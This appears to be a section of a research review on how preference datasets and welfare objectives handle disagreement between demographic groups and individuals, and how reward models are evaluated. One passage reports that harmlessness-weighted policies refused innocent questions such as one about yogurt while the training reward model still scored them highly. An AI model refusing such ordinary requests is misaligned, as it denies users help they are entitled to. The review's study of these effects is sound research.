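In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to explain two of these shifts in words. Their method asks a language model to propose rules that could explain each recorded choice, such as "select the more polite response". It then merges similar rules, tests how often each one matches people's choices, and keeps the best. The result is a short list of rules, called a constitution, that another language model can use to reconstruct the choices.

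They applied it to one group that ranked Mistral 7B unusually high and another that ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. The paper doesn't name the groups' regions, but the shifts match those for Africa and Asia. The first group's principles strongly favoured concise responses, while the second group's were more varied and often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each constitution reconstructed its own group's choices better than an uninstructed language model did, but it didn't transfer well to the other group's choices.

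This is weak evidence about either group. The first constitution came from 30 pairs of responses and the second from 80. The researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that produced them, and they selected only pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral or the second group rejected Llama. The principles may therefore describe why anyone would prefer a Mistral answer or dislike a Llama one. Running the method on other participants who made the same choices would show whether the reasons are specific to the group.

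Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit the same choices, that none of them shows how people decided, and that someone could pick the explanations that support a prejudice. The method is better for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers could then test on responses that differ only in length or detail.

### Everyday choices in five countries

Zhang and colleagues removed this confound by having everyone choose between the same responses in a survey separate from Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and chose one of four responses to each.

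One response was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and custom, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

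Traditional or survival responses scored 0, balanced ones 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression ones 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average across their choices, excluding choices of the default answer. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly in each of the four corners. The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

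Random clicking would produce some of this spread. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person would see about seven on each. Someone who clicked at random would pick the default answer about a quarter of the time, leaving about five usable choices. An average of five choices varies a lot, so about a third of random clickers would score below 0.32 or above 0.68. Researchers could estimate the stable part of the spread by splitting each person's prompts into two halves, scoring each half separately, and comparing the scores.

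The design also favoured finding disagreement between individuals. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues looked for the values that most clearly distinguished one person's preferences from another's, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out. Other dimensions, or prompts about religion or politics, might separate countries more, since people in different countries have little reason to disagree about a headline for a holiday blog.

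Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place each answer relative to the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned toward both secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people had preference scores at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more oriented toward survival than every model, or both.

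The models' answers wouldn't necessarily displease 59% of people. A person's score comes from a handful of choices, while a model's is an average over all the prompts, so someone with the same tastes as the models could fall below the cutoff by chance. The cutoff also depends on the lowest-scoring models, so adding one very traditional model could raise the 41% considerably. The models' lean is clearer than the percentage, though it was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

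The models' lean is a difference between their answers and people's preferences, not a difference between countries. If many people in each country want more traditional answers, protecting the worst-off country would do little for them.

### What demographic traits explain beyond nationality

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, provide evidence on how much other traits matter beyond nationality. They had ten language models answer the European Social Survey's questions about values and opinions. They then scored how close each model's answers were to those of each of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested which traits predicted closeness.

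The largest gap was between countries. Averaged over the models, Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, people in the most comfortable households 0.039 higher than those in the least comfortable, and women 0.010 higher than men. The country gaps barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have a similar mix of age, education, income and other traits, so these differences did not explain them.

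Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Fifteen demographic traits together explained about the same amount or less. Using both raised the figure to between 28% and 43%, so the traits add information beyond country, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Including interactions between the traits added little, which suggests that the separate effects of religion, income and so on capture most of what these traits can predict.

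On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most models than it did on the broader set of questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set may partly capture each country's political climate and media. They also describe a parallel dispute among survey researchers, some of whom argue that values vary far more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as powerful cultural units.

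These percentages measure closeness to a model, and they could understate how much groups differ from one another because two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions. They are also based on survey answers, not preferences between responses.

How much demographics matter also depends on the task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) examined five sets of ratings in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Demographic traits strongly predicted how offensive or polite people found a text and how they judged doctors' communication with patients, but only weakly predicted safety ratings in DICES, where the same raters judged every conversation. The raters judged single texts or conversations and did not choose between responses, but the results are a reason not to apply one estimate of group disagreement to every kind of prompt.

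### Groups, individuals and inconsistency

People's recorded choices can differ because their groups have different average preferences, because individuals within a group have different tastes, or because the same person answers differently on another day. Separating individual taste from inconsistency requires either repeated judgments or a test of whether a person's past choices predict their later ones.

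Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a test of the second kind. Their reward model adds a personal adjustment for each participant to a part that everyone shares. If people have stable individual tastes, these adjustments should improve predictions of choices left out of training.

Adjusting the model to individual people did not noticeably improve its predictions. For 200 Community Alignment annotators who had answered in English, the full model correctly predicted about 67% of choices on held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the general reward model it started from. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 pairs each made no difference, and adjustments learned from only five of a new person's pairs made predictions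 slightly worse. On PRISM, preferences fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices no better than preferences fitted to a randomly chosen participant.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that the method could find personal tastes when they exist. With simulated users who had opposing tastes, each user's own fitted preferences were about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half of the participants on each side of it, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the artificial preference was strong and simple, and they acknowledge that real tastes could be weaker or could depend on features the reward model doesn't represent well.

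A stable difference between demographic groups would also have shown up in this test, because every member's personal adjustment would have included it. The result therefore counts against large stable differences between individuals or between groups, at least among people answering in English. It doesn't rule out smaller differences, and the modest correlation that Wojtowicz and colleagues found between their two half-sample estimates suggests that some exist.

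People's inconsistency in their own choices probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a user, asked ten participants to repeat their choices after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where their original preference was slight. People would repeat 68% of their choices if they picked the response they generally like better 80% of the time. If PRISM and Community Alignment participants were equally inconsistent, even a perfect model of each person's tastes would predict only about 80% of their choices. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only ten people.

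In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different people happened to rate the same response to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 other cases, one person rated identical responses, and the scores differed by 6 points on average. This suggests that ratings vary much more between people than within one person. But the people who rated identical responses mostly saw them side by side, so they could easily give matching scores, and many of the prompts shared by different people were greetings such as "Hello".

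Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dataset. They compared each person's ratings of very similar prompts and responses, and 136 of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points. They also examined 44 exact repetitions, but included only those whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the average difference of 35 points doesn't describe typical behaviour. In 25 of the 44 cases, they judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. One participant rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100.

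If some groups rated less consistently than others, their inconsistency could look like a disagreement between groups. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. But the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

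The table shows which sources of disagreement each type of evidence can measure.

| Evidence | Between groups | Between individuals | One person's inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM model rankings | Mixed with differences in prompts | No | No |
| Identical responses in PRISM | No | 40 cases | 44 cases |
| Five-country survey | Between countries | Mixed with inconsistency | No |
| Wightman and colleagues | Yes, for survey answers | Mixed with inconsistency | No |
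| Eldagla and colleagues | Not separated from individual tastes | Stable tastes only | No |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | No | No | Ten people |

Community Alignment's 2,582 prompts with ten or more annotators could be used to separate disagreement between groups from other disagreement, but nobody appears to have published this analysis. A researcher could check whether two annotators from the same group choose the same response more often than two from different groups. In the example where 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer X, two people from the same group agree 52% of the time and two from different groups 48%. A four-point difference would be too small to detect on one prompt, but ten annotators form 45 pairs, so the shared prompts contain more than 116,000 pairs. The analysis would work better for age, gender and ethnicity than for nationality, since each language version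 probably has annotators mostly from one country.

### Whether demographic groups are the right unit

One reading of this evidence is that demographic groups are the wrong unit because their averages hide most disagreement. The five-country survey found people with very different preferences in every country, and country and 15 other traits together left most of the variation in Wightman and colleagues' scores unexplained. A model that suited the average Brazilian could still suit many Brazilians badly. On this reading, a developer should treat individuals as the units, group people by taste, or let users adjust the assistant themselves.

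The other reading is that small average differences can still matter, particularly on contested topics. When 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer X to Y, group membership explains only 4% of the variation in people's choices. Yet a model that always gives X matches what most of the first group prefers and goes against what most of the second group prefers.

Such differences can also add up. Suppose the same 60–40 split recurs on 100 questions and the model always gives the response the first group favours. If different members of each group are in the minority each time, people in the first group get the answer they want about 60 times and people in the second about 40 times, usually give or take 5. Group membership then explains about 80% of the variation in people's totals. But if the same people are in the minority every time, each person always or never gets the answer they want,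 and group membership still explains only 4%. In that case it is better to compare individuals than groups, because some members of both groups never get the answer they want.

For everyday requests, the evidence favours the first reading's claim that group averages differ little. But its remedy, treating individuals as the units, is less promising than it sounds, because Eldagla and colleagues could not find stable personal tastes. Much of the disagreement within groups may be inconsistency, or may depend on the particular prompt, and weighting people differently would not resolve either.

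It is still unclear how much demographic groups disagree on contested topics. PRISM has many prompts about abortion, religion and war, but few responses that several people judged. Community Alignment has thousands of shared prompts, but the instructions for writing its fixed list of prompts excluded politics. To measure the disagreement, researchers would need to show large samples of each group the same responses on contested topics, and ask some participants again a few days later.

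## How recruitment, response choice and rating format change the results

Before an objective combines people's utilities, the developer has already influenced those utilities by choosing whom to recruit, which responses to show them and how they record their opinions. If these choices change the final model more than switching from average welfare to max-min would, they deserve attention first.

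Recruitment alone can change which policy an objective selects. In the earlier three-policy example, average welfare selected policy A for a population with a 30% minority. Suppose a developer instead weights each group by its share of the raters. Average welfare then selects A until the minority supplies half of the raters, B from there to two-thirds, and C above two-thirds. Max-min selects C as long as any minority raters take part. If none do, average welfare, Nash welfare and max-min all select A, because they compare only the majority's utilities of 10, 7 and 5.

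### Letting a few people choose for everyone

In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues ask what happens when a few people pick a model for a whole population. They write that they would ideally train a new model on each group's feedback, but as an approximation they let each group pick its favourite from the 21 existing models.

Each simulation draws a group of people at random from the census-matched US sample. It averages the opening ratings each person gave each model, then averages those figures across the group. Everyone in the population must then use the model with the highest average. A population's welfare is the average rating its own members gave that model. Repeating the draw many times shows how high or low welfare tends to be.

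The researchers compare seven ways of sampling people. Four draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample, and three draw 100 people from a single group: men, White participants, or people aged 45 and over. The researchers measure welfare for the full sample and for the people each single-group sample excludes (those who are not male, not White, or under 45). They repeat everything with a second measure, the share of conversations in which a person picked the model when it appeared, which doesn't depend on how people use the rating slider.

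Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. In a draw of 10 people, only about six have rated any given model, compared with about 63 in a draw of 100. *PEARL* reported that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of more than 13 points for every model. The standard error is therefore at least 5 points when averaging over six people and at least 1.6 points when averaging over 63. If several models are within a few points of one another, the ratings from a draw of 10 people can hardly distinguish them.

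Letting only one group choose the model tended to lower the welfare of people outside that group. The full sample had lower welfare when only US men chose than when a representative draw of 100 people from the whole sample did. The representative draw was at least as likely as the US men to reach any given level of welfare.

By contrast, letting 100 White people choose appeared to give the full US sample higher average welfare than letting 100 representative people choose, but it left non-White participants worse off. Most of the sample is White, so a White-only group estimates the majority's favourite more precisely. A developer who looked only at average welfare would see excluding non-White people as an improvement, even though it has the same effect as giving their welfare zero weight.

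Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns in the UK sample and when they filled in missing ratings with statistical predictions. They chart the welfare distributions but don't state the differences in points, so it is hard to say how much an unlucky sample would affect users.

The people sampled to choose a model are also among those whose welfare is measured. A draw of 100 with replacement from 230 Americans includes about 81 different people, over a third of the population. Part of a larger sample's advantage therefore comes from choosing a model that suits its own members' recorded ratings. Having half the sample choose the model and the other half judge it would remove that part of the advantage.

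Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the group results, like PRISM's model rankings, reflect both differences in taste and differences in what people asked about. They also warn that their samples are too small to be representative on traits the census quotas don't cover.

No method of recruitment could have made one of these models satisfy most people. The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

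Models rank differently in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare pairs of models. Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings of the 14 models that both datasets cover, using the same number of comparisons for every pair. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM, and some open models, such as Zephyr 7B, ranked much higher. The difference can't be attributed to recruitment alone, because Chatbot Arena's visitors ask more about code and practical tasks, while PRISM's participants were instructed to discuss values and controversies.

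### Choosing whose labels to buy

After recruiting people, a developer has to decide how many preference labels to buy from each of them. Ding and colleagues study a developer who uses a language model to predict everyone's preferences and can afford to replace only some of the predictions with labels from the people themselves. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others, so buying the same number of labels from everyone leaves some people poorly represented.

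Each guess is a probability. If the model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers the first response, the squared error is 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they prefer the second. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses about them, and buying a label reduces the error on that comparison to zero.

The developer doesn't know the errors before buying the labels, so the method estimates them with three larger language models. If the original guess is p and the larger models' average guess is μ, the expected error is

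s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

When p is 0.9 and μ is 0.2, s is about 0.65. When both are 0.5, s is 0.25. The method therefore prioritizes collecting labels for questions on which the original model is confident and the larger models disagree with it, over questions on which all the models are unsure.

The value of buying a label from person i is then roughly

(s / number of prompts) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

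The weight wᵢ is how much the person matters in the application, and ρ is the curvature parameter, which corresponds to p in the p-means. Ding and colleagues set the constant ε to 0.5. At ρ = −5, someone with a utility of 0.75 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.85. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's estimated utility and repeats. The researchers prove that this simple procedure finds the best possible set of purchases if the error estimates are taken as given.

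The test uses Roleplay, a collection of invented user profiles with synthetic preferences, and collects 20% of the labels. One setting maximizes the plain average. The other doubles the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, called the target group, and sets ρ to −5. The table shows utility on a 100-point scale for the African profiles. The other three main collections gave similar results.

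| How the labels were chosen | Average | Lowest-utility tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By estimated welfare gain, plain average | **90.4** | **87.5** | 90.4 |
| By estimated welfare gain, priority for target and low utility | 90.2 | 87.1 | **94.4** |

Choosing labels well raises the average by almost 5 points over choosing them at random. Changing the welfare setting barely moves the average, but it gives the target group another 4 points. With the curvature parameter ρ at 1, doubling the target group's weight raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and sent more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5, which puts more emphasis on the worst off, raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.3 points. The effect was small because estimated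 errors, rather than current utilities, mostly determined where the labels went.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting labels, using direct preference optimization. When their method prioritized the target group and low utility, buying 20% of the true labels gave 75–86% of the improvement in average utility that buying all of them would have given, compared with 50–59% for the best rival method. The method beat that rival by only 0.30 to 0.52 points on average, which implies that even buying all the true labels would raise average utility by only about one or two points over relying entirely on guesses.

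In a further test on two of the collections, the researchers trained policies under four welfare settings. Changing the setting changed each measure of utility by at most 0.13 points on new comparisons for the same profiles. Choosing labels by estimated welfare gain, rather than at random or by the original model's uncertainty, raised utility by at least 0.37 points, so the choice of labels mattered about three times as much as the welfare setting. The target group's advantage in the labels mostly disappeared after training, probably because all the profiles share one model and labels from one profile improve predictions for others.

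The welfare setting in this experiment determines only which labels to collect. The policy sees each user's profile and can give each user a different answer, so no single answer has to balance different users' preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't show that switching from average to max-min welfare has little effect when everyone must get the same answer.

The preferences are also synthetic. In a small additional test, 13 people ranked written responses by how well they suited an invented person's profile. The method's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random labels and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. Ding and colleagues recommend asking the people whose preferences the model is meant to represent.

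### Responses that nobody could choose

However carefully a developer recruits people and buys their labels, those people can only choose among the responses they see. Suppose a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and one of the features is religious comfort. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses:

gap = sum over features of (person's weight × difference in the feature)

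If every candidate response offers only secular comfort, as in the earlier example of a user struggling with a loss, the difference in religious comfort between candidates is always zero, and the person's weight on it drops out of the formula. Weights of +5 and −5 then fit the recorded choices equally well.

No objective can correct this, because average welfare, max-min and Nash welfare are all calculated from the estimated utilities. Max-min might prioritize a religious group whose estimated utility is low for some other reason, but it would optimize the policy for preferences that don't include religion. It can similarly optimize for the wrong preferences when a group has few annotations.

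Zhang and colleagues measured how often this problem arises by drawing sets of four responses, the usual number in preference datasets, to the everyday prompts from their five-country survey. When they drew the four independently from one model, only 15% of sets on average contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

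They then asked each model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" (negatively correlated sampling). Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. This still left 40% of sets without a traditional response. The increase shows that the models could already write such responses but rarely did by default.

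To find out whether better coverage helps training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening prompts and paired them with three sets of candidates:

- responses drawn independently from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original responses, drawn independently from 21 models
- responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with negatively correlated sampling

The researchers replaced the PRISM participants' own ratings with those of a judge built on GPT-4o, which picked the response that better expressed one chosen value. They did this separately for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values, as if every annotator cared only about that value. They then tried to teach each value to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four methods: placing ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, direct preference optimization, and group relative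 policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. The same judge compared the adapted models' answers with those of the original models.

The fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time when candidate responses were drawn with negatively correlated sampling, but only about as often as chance when they were drawn independently. Instructing one model to vary its answers was much more useful than drawing independently from 21 models. The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary sampling covers well, because training needs a contrast and a model can't learn to be more secular from a set in which every response is secular.

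Group relative policy optimization showed the same pattern. With this method, the model writes new responses during training, and the dataset supplies only the responses they are compared against, but the new responses did not make up for the similarity of those in the dataset.

The 70–90% win rates may be close to the highest this judge could record. On 120 comparisons the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 85.8% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 78.3% about survival and self-expression values. If it made errors at the same rate in the final evaluation, a model that always gave the more traditional answer would win only about 86% of comparisons.

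Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't undermine the comparison, because the same judge labelled the preferred responses and evaluated the fine-tuned models. That is mostly right, but the judge probably makes fewer mistakes when the candidates clearly differ, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner labels. People would probably also choose more consistently between clearly different responses. Cleaner labels could therefore be a real benefit of the method as well as a side effect of using a judge.

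The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference from varied candidates. Each run simulated only one taste, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when annotators disagree. It also doesn't show how strongly real people hold these preferences.

Varied candidates can also distort the results. Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, so adding a strongly traditional and a strongly secular response can change how the other responses rank. Community Alignment's later turns have no default answer, so someone who wants an ordinary reply may have to pick among four that each promote a value.

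Asking for responses with diverse values also doesn't guarantee that they vary in other ways, such as format or length. If four candidates express different values but are all short paragraphs, raters can't show a preference for lists. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that numbered or bulleted responses scored about 7 points higher than others, refusals scored 9 points lower, and each additional 100 characters was associated with an increase of nearly 3 points. These are correlations, and together the features they tested explain only about 6% of the variation in scores.

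A developer can look for responses missing from the candidates by letting people write their own. In the pilot for the five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better response when none of the candidates suited them, and asked them to write their ideal answers to four other prompts. Writing takes more effort than choosing a candidate, but it can reveal a preference that no candidate reflects.

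### Raters, scales and disagreement in the US and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, varied several design choices on the same set of human ratings. Each of the 1,095 people they recruited in the US and Germany rated five responses on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

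The prompts all concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed on 85% of them.

Some of this disagreement was between demographic groups. Men's odds of rating a response at or above a given level of toxicity were 18% lower than women's, which the paper describes as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving such a rating, a man would have about a 45% chance. For ratings of emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a White participant corresponds to 59% for a Black participant, and a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to 56% for a conservative. Participants in Germany and the US showed no statistically significant difference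 in their ratings of any of the five qualities.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness from 0 to 1. Each difference in the table favours the first option, meaning lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness.

| Design choice | Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
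|---|---|---|---|
| Rater group | Women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Rater group | Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Rater group | White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points or three | Toxicity | 0.017 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or average them | Toxicity | 0.013 |
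| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or take a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | **0.203** |
| Optimization method | Direct preference or group relative policy optimization | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Optimization method | Direct preference or group relative policy optimization | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Training on all the five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning. The effect of the rater group is about a seventh as large. It is also specific to the quality rated, since training on women's toxicity ratings didn't change emotional awareness.

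Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings received lower scores for emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores using the same definition for all groups. Black users might well score the same answers higher, so the result shows that the rater group changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that any group is served worse.

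The rating scale affects the results because direct preference optimization needs pairs in which one response is better than the other, and a two-point scale can't separate "disagree" from "strongly disagree". Ali and colleagues also removed neutral answers from the two-point version, which left fewer ratings to train on. They created the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one, so people shown only two options might have answered differently.

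Much of the effect of preserving disagreement comes from the amount of data and how the researchers broke ties. Keeping all ratings gives three times as many examples as taking one label per response, while keeping only unanimous ratings leaves about 260 of the 1,761 responses. But averaging also produces one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping all ratings. Majority voting did much worse than averaging and hardly better than using one rater's label, which lowered toxicity by 0.146. With about three raters per response and five rating options, there was often no majority, so the researchers picked a label at random. The finding that preserving disagreement is 53% more effective than majority voting may therefore apply mainly when there are few raters.

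The comparison of optimization methods is less informative about people's preferences. It used one implementation of each algorithm, and different settings could change the result. All seven models also lacked safety restrictions and were tested on provocative material, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. The differences would probably be smaller for an ordinary assistant.

### Comparing these effects with a change of objective

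None of these four studies trained policies for average welfare, max-min and Nash welfare. Three of them compared a design choice with a change in how they combined or weighted people's judgments, but none of those changes was a change of objective.

| Study | Effect of the design choice | Effect of changing the rule or weights | How comparable they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Rankings from one region move a model by up to seven places | Rank correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 between rules | Different measures |
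| Ding and colleagues | At least 0.37 points from choosing labels well | At most 0.13 points | Same measure, but the weights affect only which labels to buy |
| Ali and colleagues | 0.035 for rater gender and 0.044 for rating scale | 0.071 between averaging and majority vote | Same measure, but neither rule is a welfare objective |
| Zhang and colleagues | From about 50% to 70–90% of comparisons won | Not tested | No comparison possible |

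As a check, Kirk and colleagues combined the same PRISM ratings in several ways. One method fitted a single score per model to everyone's comparisons, as a pooled Bradley-Terry model does. Others averaged the ratings, either as recorded or after adjusting for how each person uses the scale. The models at the top and bottom kept roughly the same ranks, while those in the middle moved. This suggests that pooling and averaging would often pick similar models from a fixed list, although ranks don't show how much welfare is lost when the two approaches pick different models.

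These figures don't show that recruitment matters more than the rule. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.8 means that two rankings disagree about 21 of the 210 pairs. A single model can move seven places while changing the order of only seven pairs. To compare the two effects, Kirk and colleagues would need to report the same correlation between regions and include a rule that protects the worst-off group.

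In the US and German study, how researchers combined the raters' labels mattered more than the raters' gender. Training the models for emotional awareness as well as toxicity reduced the improvement in toxicity from 0.243 to 0.159, while emotional awareness improved about as much as when it was the only goal. This trade-off was between two qualities rather than two groups of people, but it shows that changing the goal can have a larger effect than changing the raters.

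Other researchers have used different scales again to measure the effects of changing the objective. When Srewa and colleagues trained a model on the lowest country score instead of the average, the change in the worst-off country's score ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.08 in their later study. On Community Alignment, letting a random annotator decide produced average welfare 26% below what was achievable. Neither number can be converted into a win rate against an original model or a reduction in toxicity.

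The sizes of these effects probably also depend on one another. Under average welfare, every change in the mix of raters shifts the result a little, unless the developer corrects the weights. Under max-min, the mix affects only how accurately the developer can estimate each group's utility, unless a group is missing altogether, in which case it loses all protection. Varied candidate responses should also matter more under max-min than under average welfare if the worst-off group prefers answers that models rarely write. Researchers could measure these interactions by training one policy for each combination of two rater samples, two sets of candidate responses and three objectives, twelve policies in all, and having the same people judge the answers.

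## Whether reward models and simulated users can judge the outcome

Researchers who compare ways of combining preferences usually score the trained policies with reward models fitted to the same kind of data used in training, or have a language model play the users. They seldom ask the people concerned to judge the policies. Srewa and colleagues used the same predictor of each country's answers for training and evaluation, and Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the preferences and then judge the results. These methods are inexpensive, but they mainly measure how well training met its own objective. If that objective misrepresents what a group wants, a policy can score well and still serve that group badly.

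### Scoring a policy with its own training signal

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, then scored them again with reward models held out of training. On prompts from Anthropic HH, policies that put most weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out one penalized them, so the training scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

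When the objectives concern groups of people, circular scoring also inflates the results of some objectives more than others. Suppose a developer chooses among ten policies that have no effect on anyone's welfare, and each estimate of a group's utility has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. If one group is clearly the worst off, max-min selects the policy with the highest estimate for that group, which will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Max-min would then seem to have helped that group a lot, even though it had no effect. If the developer instead maximizes the average over nine equally large groups, the errors partly cancel, and the winning estimate is only about 0.5 points too high.

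Error can also make a group seem to have lost out when it hasn't. As with the individual estimates on Community Alignment, the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low even if every group is equally well off, so a researcher might report that a group is neglected when none is. Both effects are larger for small groups, whose estimates are noisier.

Scoring the chosen policy with a second reward model, fitted to different people from the same groups, removes the first bias because that model's errors are independent of the choice. It doesn't remove the second bias, and it can't reveal mistakes that both reward models make.

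### What reward models memorize

Most reward models trained on the same dataset probably share some mistakes. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these in PRISM and an English-language subset of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models, all built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each on a different selection of participants. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. If the models trained on a pair predict the person's choice much better than the models that weren't, they have memorized the pair instead of learning a rule that covers it.

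The reward models mostly memorized easy cases. On PRISM, they were better at predicting choices from their training data when the participant's two ratings were further apart, but a wide gap hardly helped them with unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would memorize only close or controversial comparisons. Their training method used PRISM's rating gaps directly, which may partly explain the result, but they found a similar pattern on Community Alignment, where they had to estimate the gaps from several annotators' choices.

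The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. On PRISM, performance depended heavily on which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models gave higher scores to the style of generally popular models and did badly on unseen pairs in which someone preferred a response from an unpopular one. On Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen choices by annotators with no more than a secondary education. These annotators resembled the others in English proficiency and the topics they discussed, but almost all came from the second recruitment wave.

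The reward models also relied too much on simple cues. On unseen pairs, they tended to score longer responses and those that complied with the request higher, even when the participant had preferred a brief answer or a refusal.

These are associations, and they explain only part of the reward models' behaviour. But they undermine the usual held-out test, in which a researcher sets aside a random share of the comparisons. The same 21 models and recruitment waves appear in both the training and held-out data, so a reward model that has learned their quirks looks more accurate than it is. High accuracy on PRISM's held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can judge a newly trained policy, which is not one of the 21 models.

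Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or all responses from particular models. Holding out response models is more relevant to comparing objectives, because every policy under comparison is a new response model. Holding out an entire demographic group tests whether a reward model transfers to unfamiliar people, but a researcher who wants to estimate that group's welfare needs labels from it and should hold out only some of its members. The result for less-educated annotators also raises a concern about max-min. If a reward model estimates that group's welfare to be the lowest, that may be because it predicts the group's choices badly.

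*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. Leading reward models did poorly on these pairs. Policies trained from the same starting model for average, max-min and Nash welfare would probably also be about equally competent but suited to different people.

### PRISM participants judge the models trained on their data

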